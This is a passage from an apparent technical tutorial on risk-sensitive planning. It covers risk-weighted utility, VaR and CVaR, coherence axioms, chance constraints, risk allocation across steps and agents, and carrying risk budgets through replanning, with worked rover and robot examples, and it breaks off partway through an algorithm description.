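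Utilities measure how much an agent wants each outcome, and probabilities measure how likely each act is to produce it. Buchak argues that to pursue goals sensibly, an agent must also decide how much a guaranteed minimum matters compared with a chance of something better. Weighting outcomes by probability alone is itself a substantive choice, and she argues that an agent may reasonably make a different one. On her account, someone who makes the Allais choices can be pursuing consistent goals in a consistent way.

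She supports this with a representation theorem, whose axioms are strictly weaker than those of expected utility. If an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms, the preferences determine a unique probability function, a unique risk function, and a utility function that is unique except for its zero point and unit. The theorem shifts the dispute to whether rationality requires the stronger axioms of expected utility, though it doesn't prove that REU is rational.

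The main objection is that these preferences are inconsistent. Suppose that before you choose, someone will tell you whether the winning ticket is among 35–100. If it is, A and B pay the same, and so do C and D. If it isn't, A is identical to C and B to D, so your reason for choosing between A and B seems to apply equally to C and D. Only one ticket can win, so it is hard to see why the prize for tickets 35–100 should affect how much you care about the prize for ticket 1.

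Buchak answers that the money on those tickets changes the gamble as a whole. If they pay $2,400, B has a guaranteed minimum that A lacks, but if they pay $0, neither option guarantees anything. Someone who cares about the minimum therefore has a reason to treat the two choices differently.

REU keeps part of the sure-thing principle. Shared outcomes still cancel when all the options put the states of the world in the same order from worst to best. The Allais options don't, because ticket 1 pays less than tickets 35–100 under A and more under D. *The sure-thing principle and the comonotonic sure-thing principle* (Wakker, 1996) shows that the difference between the full principle and this restricted version is exactly what separates expected utility from rank-dependent theories.

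Breaking independence can also lead an agent to pay to avoid a coin toss between two options it considers equally good. An agent with r(p) = p² is indifferent between $25 for sure and a half chance of $100. If a coin toss decides which of the two it gets, it has a quarter chance of nothing, a half chance of $25 and a quarter chance of $100. It values this at 0.75² × 25 + 0.25² × 75 = $18.75, so it would pay up to $6.25 to avoid the toss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2024 alternative by Bottomley and Williamson, called weighted-linear utility, which allows the Allais choices without this consequence.

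The coin-toss case seems harder to defend than the Allais choices, because no appealing guarantee is at stake beyond the $25 the agent could already have. It doesn't show that caring about the minimum is irrational, but an agent that does so in Buchak's way also has to dislike some harmless-looking randomisation. (Further objections concern what such an agent does when it chooses more than once.)

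### Value at risk and CVaR

Financial risk measures usually describe costs, so larger numbers are worse. The 95% value at risk (VaR) is the smallest amount that the cost has at least a 95% chance of not exceeding. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over a chosen worst fraction of cases, such as the worst 5%.

Suppose a project has the following possible costs.

| Cost | Probability | Chance of a higher cost |
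| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 90% | 10% |
| 20 | 6% | 4% |
| 100 | 3% | 1% |
| 500 | 1% | 0% |

The expected cost is 9.2. The 95% VaR is 20, since the chance of a higher cost is only 4%. The worst 5% of cases consist of the 1% at 500, the 3% at 100, and one of the six percentage points at 20. The CVaR is their average, (0.01 × 500 + 0.03 × 100 + 0.01 × 20) / 0.05 = 164.

If the largest cost rises from 500 to 5,000, the VaR is still 20, but the CVaR rises to 1,064.

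The calculation has to split the 6% of outcomes that cost 20, because only some of them belong to the worst 5%. Averaging only the costs above the VaR would give 200, and averaging those at or above it would give 92. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extends CVaR to cases like this, which are common because many models use a finite list of scenarios.

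A formula from their earlier work avoids having to find the worst cases first. With β for the worst fraction and Z for the cost,

CVaR(Z) = min over t of { t + (1/β) E[max(Z − t, 0)] }

Here t is a trial cut-off, and the second term is the average amount by which the cost exceeds t, multiplied by 1/β. In the example, 1/β is 20. A cut-off of 0 gives 184, a cut-off of 20 gives 20 + 20 × (0.03 × 80 + 0.01 × 480) = 164, and a cut-off of 100 gives 180. The minimum is the CVaR, and the cut-off that achieves it is the VaR. The minimum occurs there because raising t by one unit adds 1 to the first term and subtracts P(Z > t)/β from the second, which lowers the total only while the chance of exceeding t is greater than β.

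The formula is useful for planning because a computer can search for the best plan and the best t together. Rockafellar and Uryasev used it to choose investment portfolios in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*. Minimising the CVaR also gave them the VaR.

For gains, CVaR averages the lowest results. If the rover with ten crossings always takes the short route, it earns 94.7 points on average, but only about 20 in the worst 5% of missions. If it always takes the long route, it earns 79.6 on average and about 71 in the worst 5%. A risk-neutral operator choosing between these two plans would pick the short route, while one who ranked them by CVaR would pick the long route.

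Applied once to gains, CVaR is a special case of Buchak's formula in which utility equals the amount gained, and r is zero up to 1 − β and then rises in a straight line to 1. Outcomes outside the worst fraction therefore have no weight. If the cost of 0 in the table rose to 10, the project would cost more in 90% of cases, but its CVaR would still be 164. It therefore often makes sense to combine CVaR with the average, or to limit CVaR while minimising the average.

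CVaR also makes learning from experience slower. *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures* (Tamar, Chow and colleagues, 2015) studies systems that run a policy many times and adjust it to reduce risk. Its update for CVaR uses only the runs whose cost exceeds the VaR. With a worst fraction of 5%, about 19 runs in 20 only help to estimate the VaR.

### When spreading a risk raises value at risk

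Suppose a bank can make two independent loans, each with a 4% chance of losing 100. Either loan alone has a 95% VaR of 0, because the chance of any loss is below 5%. Together they have a 1 − 0.96² = 7.84% chance of at least one loss, so their 95% VaR is 100. If the bank instead lends twice as much to a single borrower, it has a 4% chance of losing 200, but its VaR is 0. A bank that minimised VaR would therefore put all its money into one loan.

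CVaR is lower when the money is spread across two borrowers. The average loss over the worst 5% of cases is 80 for one loan, 160 for a double loan to one borrower, and 103.2 for the two separate loans.

*Simulation of Coherent Risk Measures Based on Generalized Scenarios* argues for replacing VaR partly because it discourages diversification and ignores the size of the largest losses. However, a cap on VaR is equivalent to a limit on the probability of exceeding a given loss, which makes sense when all losses beyond that amount are equally bad. For example, loans to two borrowers have a greater chance of some loss than a double loan to one borrower, so the double loan is safer if losing 100 would already bankrupt the bank.

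### The coherence axioms

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a risk measure should have and called a measure coherent if it has all four. For a risk measure ρ and costs Z and W, the properties are as follows.

| Axiom | Statement | What it requires | A measure that fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monotonicity | If Z ≤ W in every case, ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(W) | An option that never costs more is never riskier | Average plus two standard deviations |
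| Translation invariance | ρ(Z + a) = ρ(Z) + a | A sure extra cost adds exactly its own amount | Standard deviation alone |
| Positive homogeneity | ρ(λZ) = λρ(Z) for λ ≥ 0 | Doubling every cost doubles the risk | Entropic risk measure |
| Subadditivity | ρ(Z + W) ≤ ρ(Z) + ρ(W) | Combining two risks never adds to their total | Value at risk |

Tamar and colleagues use convexity instead of subadditivity, which means that the risk of a weighted average of two options is never greater than the same weighted average of their risks. The two conditions are equivalent when the risk measure is positively homogeneous.

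Some popular risk measures violate monotonicity, the requirement that an option that never costs more than another should not be rated riskier. One such measure is the average cost plus two standard deviations. It gives a sure cost of 100 a score of 100. A 90% chance of paying 100 and a 10% chance of paying nothing can only be better, but its average is 90 and its standard deviation is 30, so it scores 150. The measure counts the possible saving as risk. Tamar and colleagues describe a coherent alternative, the mean-semideviation, which counts only deviations above the average and gives the second option at most 99.5.

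Translation invariance comes from treating risk as an amount of money. Foellmer and Weber, in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures*, define the risk of a financial position as the extra capital needed to make it acceptable. If the position loses 10 more in every outcome, it needs 10 more in capital.

Positive homogeneity is the easiest axiom to doubt. Losing $200,000 may be far more than twice as bad as losing $100,000 if the larger loss means ruin. The entropic measure allows for this. With α at 0.01, the risk of a half chance of a $200 cost is $143, more than double the $62 for a half chance of a $100 cost. The measure satisfies the other three properties in this example, where risks are independent. When risks are perfectly matched, it also violates subadditivity, because doubling a cost more than doubles its measured risk. It does satisfy convexity, and the wider class of convex risk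 measures requires convexity but not positive homogeneity.

An agent can therefore satisfy every axiom of expected utility while using a measure that is incoherent in this technical sense. Coherence also doesn't determine how cautious to be, since the average cost, the worst possible cost, and CVaR at every level in between are all coherent measures.

### The worst average over a set of distributions

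Every coherent measure can be written in another way. Tamar and colleagues state the theorem for problems with finitely many outcomes. A measure is coherent exactly when there is a closed, bounded and convex set U of probability distributions such that

ρ(Z) = max over Q in U of E_Q[Z]

where E_Q is the average under distribution Q. The agent calculates the expected cost under every distribution in the set and uses the highest. This is called the dual representation, and U is called the risk envelope.

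It is easy to check that the highest average cost over a set of distributions is a coherent measure. Each average satisfies the first three axioms, and taking the highest preserves them. Subadditivity holds because the combined cost Z + W is averaged under a single distribution, whereas Z and W evaluated separately can each be averaged under their own worst distribution. Proving the converse, that every coherent measure has such a set, takes more mathematics.

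For CVaR, the set contains every distribution that multiplies each original probability by at most 1/β, which is 20 when β is 5%. In the project example, the worst distribution in the set raises the chance of a 500 cost from 1% to 20% and the chance of a 100 cost from 3% to 60%. The remaining 20% goes to the cost of 20. The average cost is then 0.2 × 500 + 0.6 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 = 164, the same CVaR as before.

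The agent with r(p) = p² and utility equal to money can be described similarly. It values a half chance of $100 at $25, as if the chance of winning could be anywhere from 25% to 75% and it assumed the lowest. So its choice of $26 over the gamble doesn't show whether it trusts the stated probability and cares more about losing, or suspects that the true probability might be lower.

This agent values a bet on either heads or tails as if that side had a 25% chance. No single belief about the coin fits both valuations, because the worst distribution depends on the bet, so it would be wrong to call the agent a pessimist about the coin.

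The cap on probabilities also limits how much weight CVaR gives to very rare disasters. Suppose a cost of 1,000,000 has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring, and the cost is otherwise zero. The expected cost is 1. CVaR over the worst 5% of cases multiplies the probability by 20, giving a value of 20. Under the entropic measure with α at 0.01, the same risk is equivalent to a certain cost of about 998,600.

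## Limits on the probability of failure

A chance constraint rules out every policy whose probability of failure exceeds a set limit. It does not change how an agent values outcomes, whereas a utility function or a risk measure builds caution into those values. *Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes and Cooper, 1959) introduced the method for planning over time under uncertainty and illustrated it with an industrial example. By the 1970s, according to Ono and colleagues, researchers in water management were combining it with dynamic programming, which works backward from the last step.

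For a mission of N steps and a threshold Δ, the constraint is

P(failure at any step from 1 to N) ≤ Δ

For the rover with ten crossings, failure means losing the rover, N is 10 and Δ is 5%.

Some limits are impossible to meet. The rover's safest plan, ten long crossings, has a 1.0% chance of loss. If the limit were 0.5%, no plan would meet it, and the operator would have to relax the limit or cancel the mission.

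### Limits on average cost and on single steps

A constrained Markov decision process limits the expected total of some quantity, such as fuel use, instead of a probability. *Dual Formulation for Chance Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path* (Alyassi and Khonji, 2023) defines both this process and the chance-constrained version, in which each state has some probability of being a failure.

Kim and Jang give an example in which the difference matters. Two strategies each have two stages, and each stage costs 0 or 1 with equal probability. In the first strategy, one coin toss sets the cost of both stages, and in the second, each stage has its own toss. Both have an average total cost of 1. With a budget of 1, the first strategy overspends half the time and the second a quarter of the time. With ten stages and a budget of 9, the first still overspends half the time, but the second does so only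 about once in 1,000 runs. Each stage has the same distribution of costs under both strategies, so a planner has to examine the total cost of a run to tell them apart.

The two kinds of limit are equivalent if a failure has a cost of 1, everything else has a cost of 0, and a failure ends the run. The expected cost then equals the probability of failure, as it does for the rover. The limits differ when failures can repeat. For example, if a submarine has a 1% chance of drifting into a forbidden zone and always stays there for five steps, the expected number of violations, counting one per step, is 0.05. A limit of 0.02 on the expected number would rule this plan out, while a 2% chance constraint would allow it.

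A limit on each step allows risk to accumulate over the mission. If the operator allowed a 5% chance of loss on each crossing, the rover could take the short route every time, since its chance of loss is 1% per crossing. The chance of loss would then be 9.6% over ten crossings and 63% over a hundred. Ono and Williams (2008), in *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems with Constraints on Probability*, point out that the operator of an underwater vehicle cares about losing it during the mission, not at each instant. Engineers still use limits on single steps because they are much easier to plan with.

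The term "chance constraint" can refer to different limits. In *Chance-Constrained Inspection Viewpoint Sequencing for On-Orbit Servicing via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Carer and Abdin (2026) train a spacecraft to photograph a satellite from several viewpoints without entering a forbidden sphere around it. Small errors matter, since one planned path that just grazed the sphere had a 62% chance of entering it. Their constraint limits the average share of moves that enter the sphere. With a limit of 5% and ten independent moves, the chance of at least one violation could be as high as 40%. The method still had less than half the violation rate of planning with a fixed safety margin, while photographing a similar share of the satellite.

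With model predictive control, a common design in which the controller replans at every step, it is hard to guarantee a limit on the probability of failure over a whole mission. *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming* (2022) reports finding no such controller with a rigorous mission-wide guarantee.

### Calculating execution risk

Execution risk is the probability that a policy leads to failure between the present step and the end of the horizon. A chance constraint for the whole mission limits the execution risk at the start. Alyassi and Khonji calculate it backward from the last step. Let r(s) be the probability that state s is itself a failure, and let a be the action that the policy takes there. With n steps left,

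ERₙ(s) = r(s) + (1 − r(s)) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) ERₙ₋₁(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and ER₀(s) = r(s). Failure either happens now, or doesn't happen now and happens later. The factor 1 − r(s) prevents the formula from counting the same run twice.

The rover is at risk during each crossing, so its execution risk is the chance of loss on the next crossing, plus the chance of surviving that crossing multiplied by the execution risk afterwards. Here are the results for a plan with six long crossings followed by four short ones.

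| Crossings left | Next route | Execution risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Short | 1.00% |
| 2 | Short | 1.99% |
| 3 | Short | 2.97% |
| 4 | Short | 3.94% |
| 5 | Long | 4.04% |
| 10 | Long | 4.52% |

The plan meets the 5% limit. A fifth short crossing would raise the risk at the start to 5.4%, so the rover can take at most four.

When the agent can't see its state, it averages over its belief state. Rodrigues Quemel e Assis Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016), in *RAO*, derive execution risk for this case and use it to speed up the search for a policy. Their algorithm makes an optimistic estimate of the risk on each branch of possible events and discards the branch if even this estimate is too high.

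If a search has to stop early, optimistic risk estimates can lead it to accept an action that exceeds the risk limit. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (2018) gives an example with a limit of 2/3. The search stops before exploring one branch, whose risk it has provisionally counted as zero. It therefore accepts an action with an estimated risk of 1/4, although every deterministic policy that takes this action has a risk of 3/4.

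Failure can also mean that a running total, such as the radiation dose a patient receives, exceeds some bound. The present state then has to include the total so far. This can make the number of states very large, so Alyassi and Khonji round each added amount to a coarser scale. The resulting policy may exceed the bound on the total by a small percentage, which the planner chooses in advance.

### What a limit ignores

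A chance constraint, like value at risk, does not account for how bad a failure is. A repair plan that normally costs 50 and has a 4% chance of exceeding a budget of 100 meets a 5% limit whether an overrun brings the cost to 101 or to 10,000.

A CVaR limit of 100 over the worst 5% of cases would allow only the smaller overrun. Kim and Jang note that any strategy whose CVaR is within the budget also satisfies the corresponding chance constraint, but that the reverse is false. The CVaR limit is therefore safer, though it can exclude plans that overspend slightly too often by trivial amounts.

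The limit also does not account for when a failure happens. Six long and four short crossings have a 4.5% chance of loss in any order, but the rover earns 86.6 points on average if it takes the short ones last and 85.0 if it takes them first. Taking them last scores higher only because the objective counts the gains that an early loss would forfeit.

The lack of any credit for extra safety can be costly too. Compared with ten long crossings, the plan with four short ones earns 7.0 more points on average and adds 3.5 percentage points to the chance of loss. This amounts to accepting one extra loss for every 200 points gained. An operator who would give up 1,000 points to save the rover should prefer ten long crossings, but a 5% limit does nothing to convey this. (There are also moral objections to treating every risk below a threshold as acceptable, which matter for how high to set one.)

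### Dividing the limit among steps

A limit on the probability of failure over a whole mission does not specify how much risk to take at each step. Ono and Williams use the example of a racing driver who wants to finish quickly with at most a 0.1% chance of hitting a wall. Driving close to the wall saves time at corners but almost none on straights, so a good driver takes nearly all of the allowed risk at the corners. Dividing the limit among steps in this way is called risk allocation.

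It relies on Boole's inequality, which holds for any events F₁ to Fₙ:

P(F₁ or F₂ or … or Fₙ) ≤ P(F₁) + P(F₂) + … + P(Fₙ)

If the limits on the probability of failure at each step add up to at most Δ, the probability of failure over the whole mission is also at most Δ, whether or not failures at different steps are independent.

The sum slightly overstates the risk. For the rover, it gives 4.6% for four short crossings and 5.5% for five, while the exact figures are 4.5% and 5.4%. With either calculation, the rover can make four crossings but not five. Ono and colleagues report that if failures at different steps are independent, the error is of the order of Δ squared, which is tiny when the limit is strict.

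Boole's inequality is also much more accurate than ellipsoidal relaxation, an older method that requires an ellipse of likely positions to fit inside the safe region. *On Feedback Design and Risk Allocation in Chance Constrained Control*, by Vitus and Tomlin, reports a small two-constraint example in which Boole's inequality was too cautious by 0.7% and ellipsoidal relaxation by 72.9%.

The simplest allocation gives every step an equal share of the limit. For the rover this is 0.5% per crossing, which rules out the short route, so the rover earns only 79.6 points on average. Giving 1% to each of the last four crossings and 0.1% to each of the first six raises the average to 86.6 points without breaking the limit.

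With ten identical crossings, the best allocation is easy to find. For a vehicle with a continuous choice of paths, Ono and Williams proposed a method called iterative risk allocation:

1. Give every step an equal share of the limit.
2. Convert each share into a safety margin, and find the best path that stays outside all the margins.
3. Find the steps at which the path touches its margin. At every other step, the actual risk is below the step's share.
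4. Reduce the share of each of those other steps to α times its old share plus 1 − α times its actual risk, where α is a fixed number between 0 and 1.
5. Divide the risk this frees equally among the steps where the path touches the margin.
6. Plan again with the new shares, and stop when the plan no longer improves noticeably.

The second step turns a problem about chance into an ordinary path-planning problem. If errors in a submarine's depth follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 metres, a step of the path allotted a 0.25% risk needs a margin of about 28 metres above the seafloor, while one allotted a 2% risk needs about 21 metres.

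For example, suppose a round has three steps, a 3% limit and α = 0.3, and each step starts with a 1% share. The path touches the margin only at the second step, where the submarine passes over an underwater hill, and the actual risk at each of the other two steps is 0.1%. The shares of those two steps each fall to 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 0.1% = 0.37%. This frees 1.26% in total, which raises the second step's share to 2.26% and lets the submarine pass closer to the top of the hill.

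The plan never gets worse from one round to the next. The reduced shares still exceed the actual risks, so the old path remains allowed, and the extra risk given to the other steps can only add options. However, the method may settle on an allocation that is not the best possible.

Ono and Williams tested the method on a simulated underwater vehicle, using real depth data from Monterey Bay in California. The vehicle had to stay as close to the seafloor as possible for 20 steps of five seconds each, with at most a 5% chance of hitting it. They compared three planners and estimated the true probability of a collision from 100,000 simulated runs for each plan.

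| Planner | Chance of collision | Average height score (lower is better) | Computing time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ellipsoidal relaxation | Below 0.001% | 99.3 | 1.9 s |
| Iterative risk allocation | 3.7% | 55.2 | 4.1 s |
| Particle control | 8.5% | 51.1 | 481.2 s |

Particle control plans against a small sample of possible disturbances, 20 in this test. Its path came closest to the seafloor but exceeded the risk limit, and planning it took almost five times as long as the vehicle would take to follow it. The best plan that meets the limit must score between 51.1 and 55.2, so iterative risk allocation came within 10% of that score.

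It still left 1.3 percentage points of the allowed risk unused, probably because a submarine that is too deep at one step tends to be too deep at the next, so Boole's inequality counts many collisions more than once. Vitus and Tomlin describe other ways to choose the shares. One is to keep them equal and scale them all until the estimated total risk reaches the limit. Another is to alternate between improving the vehicle's steering rule and improving the allocation.

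### Dividing the limit among agents

Several agents can share a single limit. *Market-based Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems* (Ono and Williams, 2009) describes two unmanned aircraft fighting a forest fire. One drops water and the other observes the fire, and the mission fails if either crashes. Both do better work at low altitude, where crashes are more likely. The water tanker gains more from flying low, so it should get most of the allowed risk.

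A central planner could work out the division if it had a full model of every aircraft. The alternative is a market in which the agents pay for risk. A coordinator announces a price p per unit of failure probability, and each agent i chooses the amount of risk Δᵢ that minimises

Jᵢ(Δᵢ) + pΔᵢ

where Jᵢ(Δᵢ) is the lowest cost at which it can do its job with that much risk. The coordinator adds up the amounts the agents ask for. If the total is above the limit, it raises the price, and if the total is below, it lowers the price. It repeats this until the two match.

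Suppose the limit is 4%, and Δ is each aircraft's share of it in percentage points. The tanker loses 9/Δ minutes by flying cautiously and the observer loses 1/Δ minutes. At a price of 4 minutes per percentage point, the tanker takes 1.5% and the observer 0.5%, so half the limit goes unused. At a price of 1, they take 3% and 1%, which uses the whole limit. They then lose 4 minutes in total, compared with 5 if each had 2%.

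The market produces the best division of risk in this example because both agents face the same price. Each takes on risk until the time saved by taking a little more would just equal the price of that extra risk, so moving risk from one agent to the other cannot reduce the total time lost.

Ono and Williams adjust the price with Brent's method, a standard numerical technique for solving equations. In simulations with eight agents, their market took an average of 37.5 seconds to find a solution, compared with 318.5 seconds for central planning and 797.8 seconds for a market that changed the price in proportion to excess demand. These times exclude communication delays. The method requires total demand for risk to change continuously with the price, and assumes that only the limit connects the agents' problems. The agents must also report their demand honestly, which is easy to arrange if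 one organisation programs them all.

### A limit compared with a price

The market price is a Lagrange multiplier, a number that converts a constraint into a penalty in the objective. Ono and colleagues use one for a single agent. They add a penalty λ to the cost of every step at which a failure occurs, then find the best policy by working backward as usual. They raise λ if the policy is too risky and lower it if the policy is safer than necessary. The search for λ typically took 10 to 30 rounds, and they ran it on real terrain data from Mars with four million possible states at each step.

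In the rover example, the short route earns 2 more points than the long one but adds 0.9 percentage points to the chance of losing the rover. If we ignore the gains that a lost rover forfeits, on this crossing and on later ones, the routes break even at a penalty of 2 / 0.009, or about 222 points per loss. At any lower penalty, a risk-neutral rover takes the short route.

Counting the forfeited gains makes a loss worse, so the break-even penalty falls. It is 138 points on the first crossing, where the gains from all ten crossings are at stake, and 212 on the last, where only that crossing's gain is at stake. As the penalty rises, the rover switches to the long route on its early crossings first.

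| Price per loss | Short crossings | Chance of loss | Average gain before paying the price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 9.6% | 94.7 |
| 175 | 5 | 5.4% | 88.2 |
| 185 | 4 | 4.5% | 86.6 |
| 200 | 2 | 2.8% | 83.3 |
| 250 | 0 | 1.0% | 79.6 |

Any penalty for a loss between about 180 and 188 gives the same plan as the 5% limit. If every crossing became twice as valuable, a rover with a fixed penalty of 185 would take the short route all ten times. Under the 5% limit, it would still take the short route only four times, and the penalties that give this plan would double to between 360 and 376.

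The better response depends on why the operator wants to avoid losing the rover. If the reason is the cost of replacing it, that cost hasn't changed, so it makes sense to take more risk for a larger gain. If the operator has promised a sponsor that the chance of loss will be at most 5%, that limit still applies.

*Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* firmly favors models in which the planner pays to correct a failure over models with chance constraints. It argues that the two can be mathematically equivalent without being economically equivalent, and it calls chance-constrained programming "seriously deficient as a modeling technique". It also finds little evidence that people who use chance constraints do so with enough care.

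This criticism is persuasive where someone can estimate what a failure costs, as in a factory that has to buy emergency supplies when it runs short. It is weaker where nobody can, and Ono and Williams give the example of weighing a scientific discovery against the loss of a submarine. An operator who sets a limit there should still calculate the price it implies, because an absurd price suggests that the limit is badly set.

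An operator can also combine a limit on the probability of failure with a penalty for each loss. With a 5% limit and a penalty of 200 points per loss, the rover would take two short crossings, since the penalty now gives it a reason to stay below the limit. If the gains doubled, the limit would stop it from taking more than four.

### Why choosing at random can help

The rover has a 4.5% chance of loss if it takes four short crossings and a 5.4% chance if it takes five, but no fixed plan has a chance of exactly 5%. The two plans score equally when the penalty for loss is about 180 points, and a small change in the penalty switches the best plan from one to the other. A fixed plan that stays within the 5% limit therefore leaves part of the allowed risk unused.

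The rover can use the rest of its allowed risk by choosing between two plans at random. If it takes five short crossings with probability 0.56 and four otherwise, its chance of loss is just under 5%. It earns 87.5 points on average, compared with 86.6 for the best fixed plan. In general, if each deterministic policy is plotted by its risk and expected reward, mixing two policies can produce any point on the straight line between them. If the best deterministic policy lies below such a line, a mixture beats it.

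Randomising can also make planning easier. Alyassi and Khonji note that when the limit is on expected cost, efficient algorithms can find the best randomised policy, but finding the best deterministic one is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time.

The drawback is that a mixture meets the limit only before the random choice is made. Once the rover has settled on five short crossings, its chance of loss is 5.4%. The limit also allows a much more extreme mixture, in which the rover takes the short route all ten times with probability 0.46 and the long route all ten times otherwise. The overall chance of loss would be 4.9%, but nearly half the time the rover would follow a plan with almost twice the permitted risk. An operator who wants every plan the rover carries out to meet the limit should therefore rule out randomising.

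### A robot in a warehouse

Arief, Akarma and Irfan (2026) tested a learning robot that mixes routes in this way in *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation*. In their simulated warehouse, the robot can drive through an area where people are picking goods or take a longer way round. Touching a person ends the trip. The robot doesn't know in advance how large the penalty is for crossing each part of the floor, and it sometimes slips sideways.

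The robot plans with a standard shortest-path algorithm, which finds the route whose moves have the lowest total weight. To account for danger, the researchers add −λ ln(1 − p) to the weight of a move with an estimated contact probability p. The logarithms turn a product into a sum, so the added weights along a route total λ times the negative logarithm of the chance of completing it without contact. Unlike Boole's inequality, this is exact for a fixed route if contacts on different moves are independent.

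After each trip k, the robot updates the price λ:

λₖ₊₁ = λₖ + (η/√k) × (cₖ − Δ)

Here cₖ is 1 if the trip ended in contact and 0 otherwise, Δ is the limit on the contact rate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. The robot keeps λ between zero and a fixed maximum. With a limit of 10%, a contact raises λ nine times as much as a safe trip lowers it, so λ tends to settle where about one trip in ten ends in contact.

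Without a limit, the contact rate was 0.307. Arief and colleagues then set limits from 0.30 down to 0.02, and the average contact rate stayed within each one. From the loosest limit to the strictest, the average contact rate fell from 0.268 to 0.011, while the average cost of a trip rose by about 50%, from 22.41 to 33.99.

At limits of 0.20 and 0.10, the learning robot had an average cost of 25.49, compared with 29.35 for the best single deterministic policy that met the limit. No deterministic route in this warehouse had a contact rate near 0.15, so a robot limited to one route had to take a much longer and safer one. The learning robot alternated between a risky route and a safe one.

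The comparison is slightly unfair to the deterministic policy, which meets the limit on every trip, while the learning robot meets it only on average over time. At intermediate limits, the learning robot could also exceed the limit on individual versions of the warehouse even though the average across versions was acceptable. A person in the picking area faces the full risk of the risky route whenever the robot takes it. An average may be a reasonable standard for a warehouse robot that makes thousands of trips, if each contact is minor, but it offers little protection to a rover that makes only one journey.

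## Updating a risk budget as observations arrive

A rover that makes only one journey needs a risk limit that holds for the whole journey. But it rarely follows one plan from start to finish, because it replans as it learns more. Each time it replans, it needs to know how likely failure is from then on and how much failure probability it may still take, which is its remaining risk budget. People easily confuse the two, but the likelihood of failure depends on the evidence, while the remaining budget depends on what the operator promised at the start.

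Suppose the operator wants results early, so the rover with ten crossings takes its four short crossings first and survives them. The six long crossings that remain have a 0.6% chance of loss, whereas the whole plan had a 4.5% chance at the start. The chance fell because the rover has already made its most dangerous crossings, not because the ground turned out to be safer. If the chance of loss per crossing were unknown, surviving would also be evidence about that chance. The remaining 0.6% is well below the operator's original 5% limit, which raises the question of whether the rover can take the short route again.

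### Subtracting, conditioning and resetting

The answer depends on how the operator updates the limit.

| Rule | Calculation | Risk the rover may still take | Routes it may take next | Chance of loss for the whole mission |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subtract the risk taken | 5% − 4 × 1% | 1.0% | Six long | 4.5% |
| Condition on survival | 1 − 0.95/0.9606 | 1.1% | Six long | 4.5% |
| Reset at every step | Back to 5% | 5.0% | Six short | 9.6% |

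Under the subtraction rule, the risk of each action is deducted from the budget and isn't restored if nothing goes wrong. The rover took a 1% risk on each short crossing, so those amounts stay deducted even though it crossed safely. By Boole's inequality, the total chance of loss can't exceed the sum of the risks deducted. If failures can repeat, the same sum limits their expected number.

Conditioning starts from the promise of a 95% chance of surviving all ten crossings. The rover had a 96.06% chance of surviving the first four, so it needs a 0.95/0.9606 = 98.9% chance of surviving the other six. In general, if the limit was Δ and the rover has survived a risk of q, the new limit is

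Δ′ = (Δ − q) / (1 − q)

Conditioning on survival leaves a larger remaining risk budget than subtracting the risk already taken, because later risks matter only if the rover survives to take them. The difference grows with the risk. After a rover survives a 40% risk under a 50% limit, subtraction leaves 10% and conditioning leaves 16.7%. Conditioning assumes that a failure ends the mission. With limits of a few per cent, the two rules give nearly the same result, and subtraction is easier to audit.

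If the budget resets to 5% after each crossing the rover survives, the rover can make ten short crossings. Even a single reset after the first four would let it make five more short crossings and one long one, with an overall 8.7% chance of loss.

The harm from resetting depends on when the risks occur in the plan. In the plan with the highest average gain, the short crossings come at the end. A rover that keeps following that plan while resetting at every step makes only five short crossings, and its chance of loss is 5.4%. This still exceeds the limit, but by so little that a test might not reveal the mistake.

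A reset is right when the period the limit covers has ended. If the operator sends a second rover on a separate mission with its own 5% limit, the risks the first rover took don't count against that limit. If the operator cares about losing any rover across many missions, the limit should cover the whole programme instead. Who decides when a new mission begins also matters, because a planner that could call each crossing a new mission would have no effective limit.

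### How replanning can multiply the risk

Resets of the risk limit are often accidental. Planning a long task in full takes too much computing, so many robots use receding horizon control, in which they plan a few steps ahead, take the first step, observe, and plan again, as in model predictive control. If each new plan has its own limit on the probability of failure, the limit resets at every step.

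Huang, Huang and colleagues (2021) show in *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* how far this can go wrong. Suppose a task has T steps and a total risk limit of α, and each plan looks N steps ahead. Giving each plan a limit of αN/T, which averages α/T per step, can let the total risk reach N times the intended limit. This can happen because a plan may put all of its allowed risk on its first step. The robot takes that step, discards the safe remainder of the plan, and gets a new limit of αN/T for the next plan. After T steps, the risks it has taken can add up to αN.

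One example is a racetrack with two sharp bends. The car has a 10% chance of crashing if it takes the first bend at 100 mph or the second at 90 mph, and no chance of crashing at 70 mph. The limit on the chance of crashing is 10% for both bends together, and each plan covers the next two bends. The car plans to take the first bend at 100 mph and the second at 70 mph, which meets the limit. If it survives the first bend, it plans again with the limit reset to 10% and takes the second at 90 mph. Calculated from the start, its chance of crashing at either bend is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19%.

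The factor of N is a worst case that requires a new chance to take a large risk at every step. The rover stays below it only because its short route has a 1% chance of loss. If there were an even faster route with a 5% chance of loss, a rover that reset its limit could take it ten times, with a 40% chance of loss overall.

### A budget that carries over

The remedy that Huang and colleagues propose is to keep a running budget. They first define an interval risk bound, which limits the probability of a collision between the start and step T:

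P(collision by step T) ≤ ρ₀ + δT

Here ρ₀ is a fixed allowance and δ is an extra allowance for each step. Setting δ to zero gives a limit for a whole task, like the rover's 5%. Setting ρ₀ to zero gives a limit that grows steadily with time, such as one collision per million steps.

Their algorithm, Risk-Budget Receding Horizon Control, enforces the bound as follows:

1. Start with the initial belief state and a budget of ρ₀.
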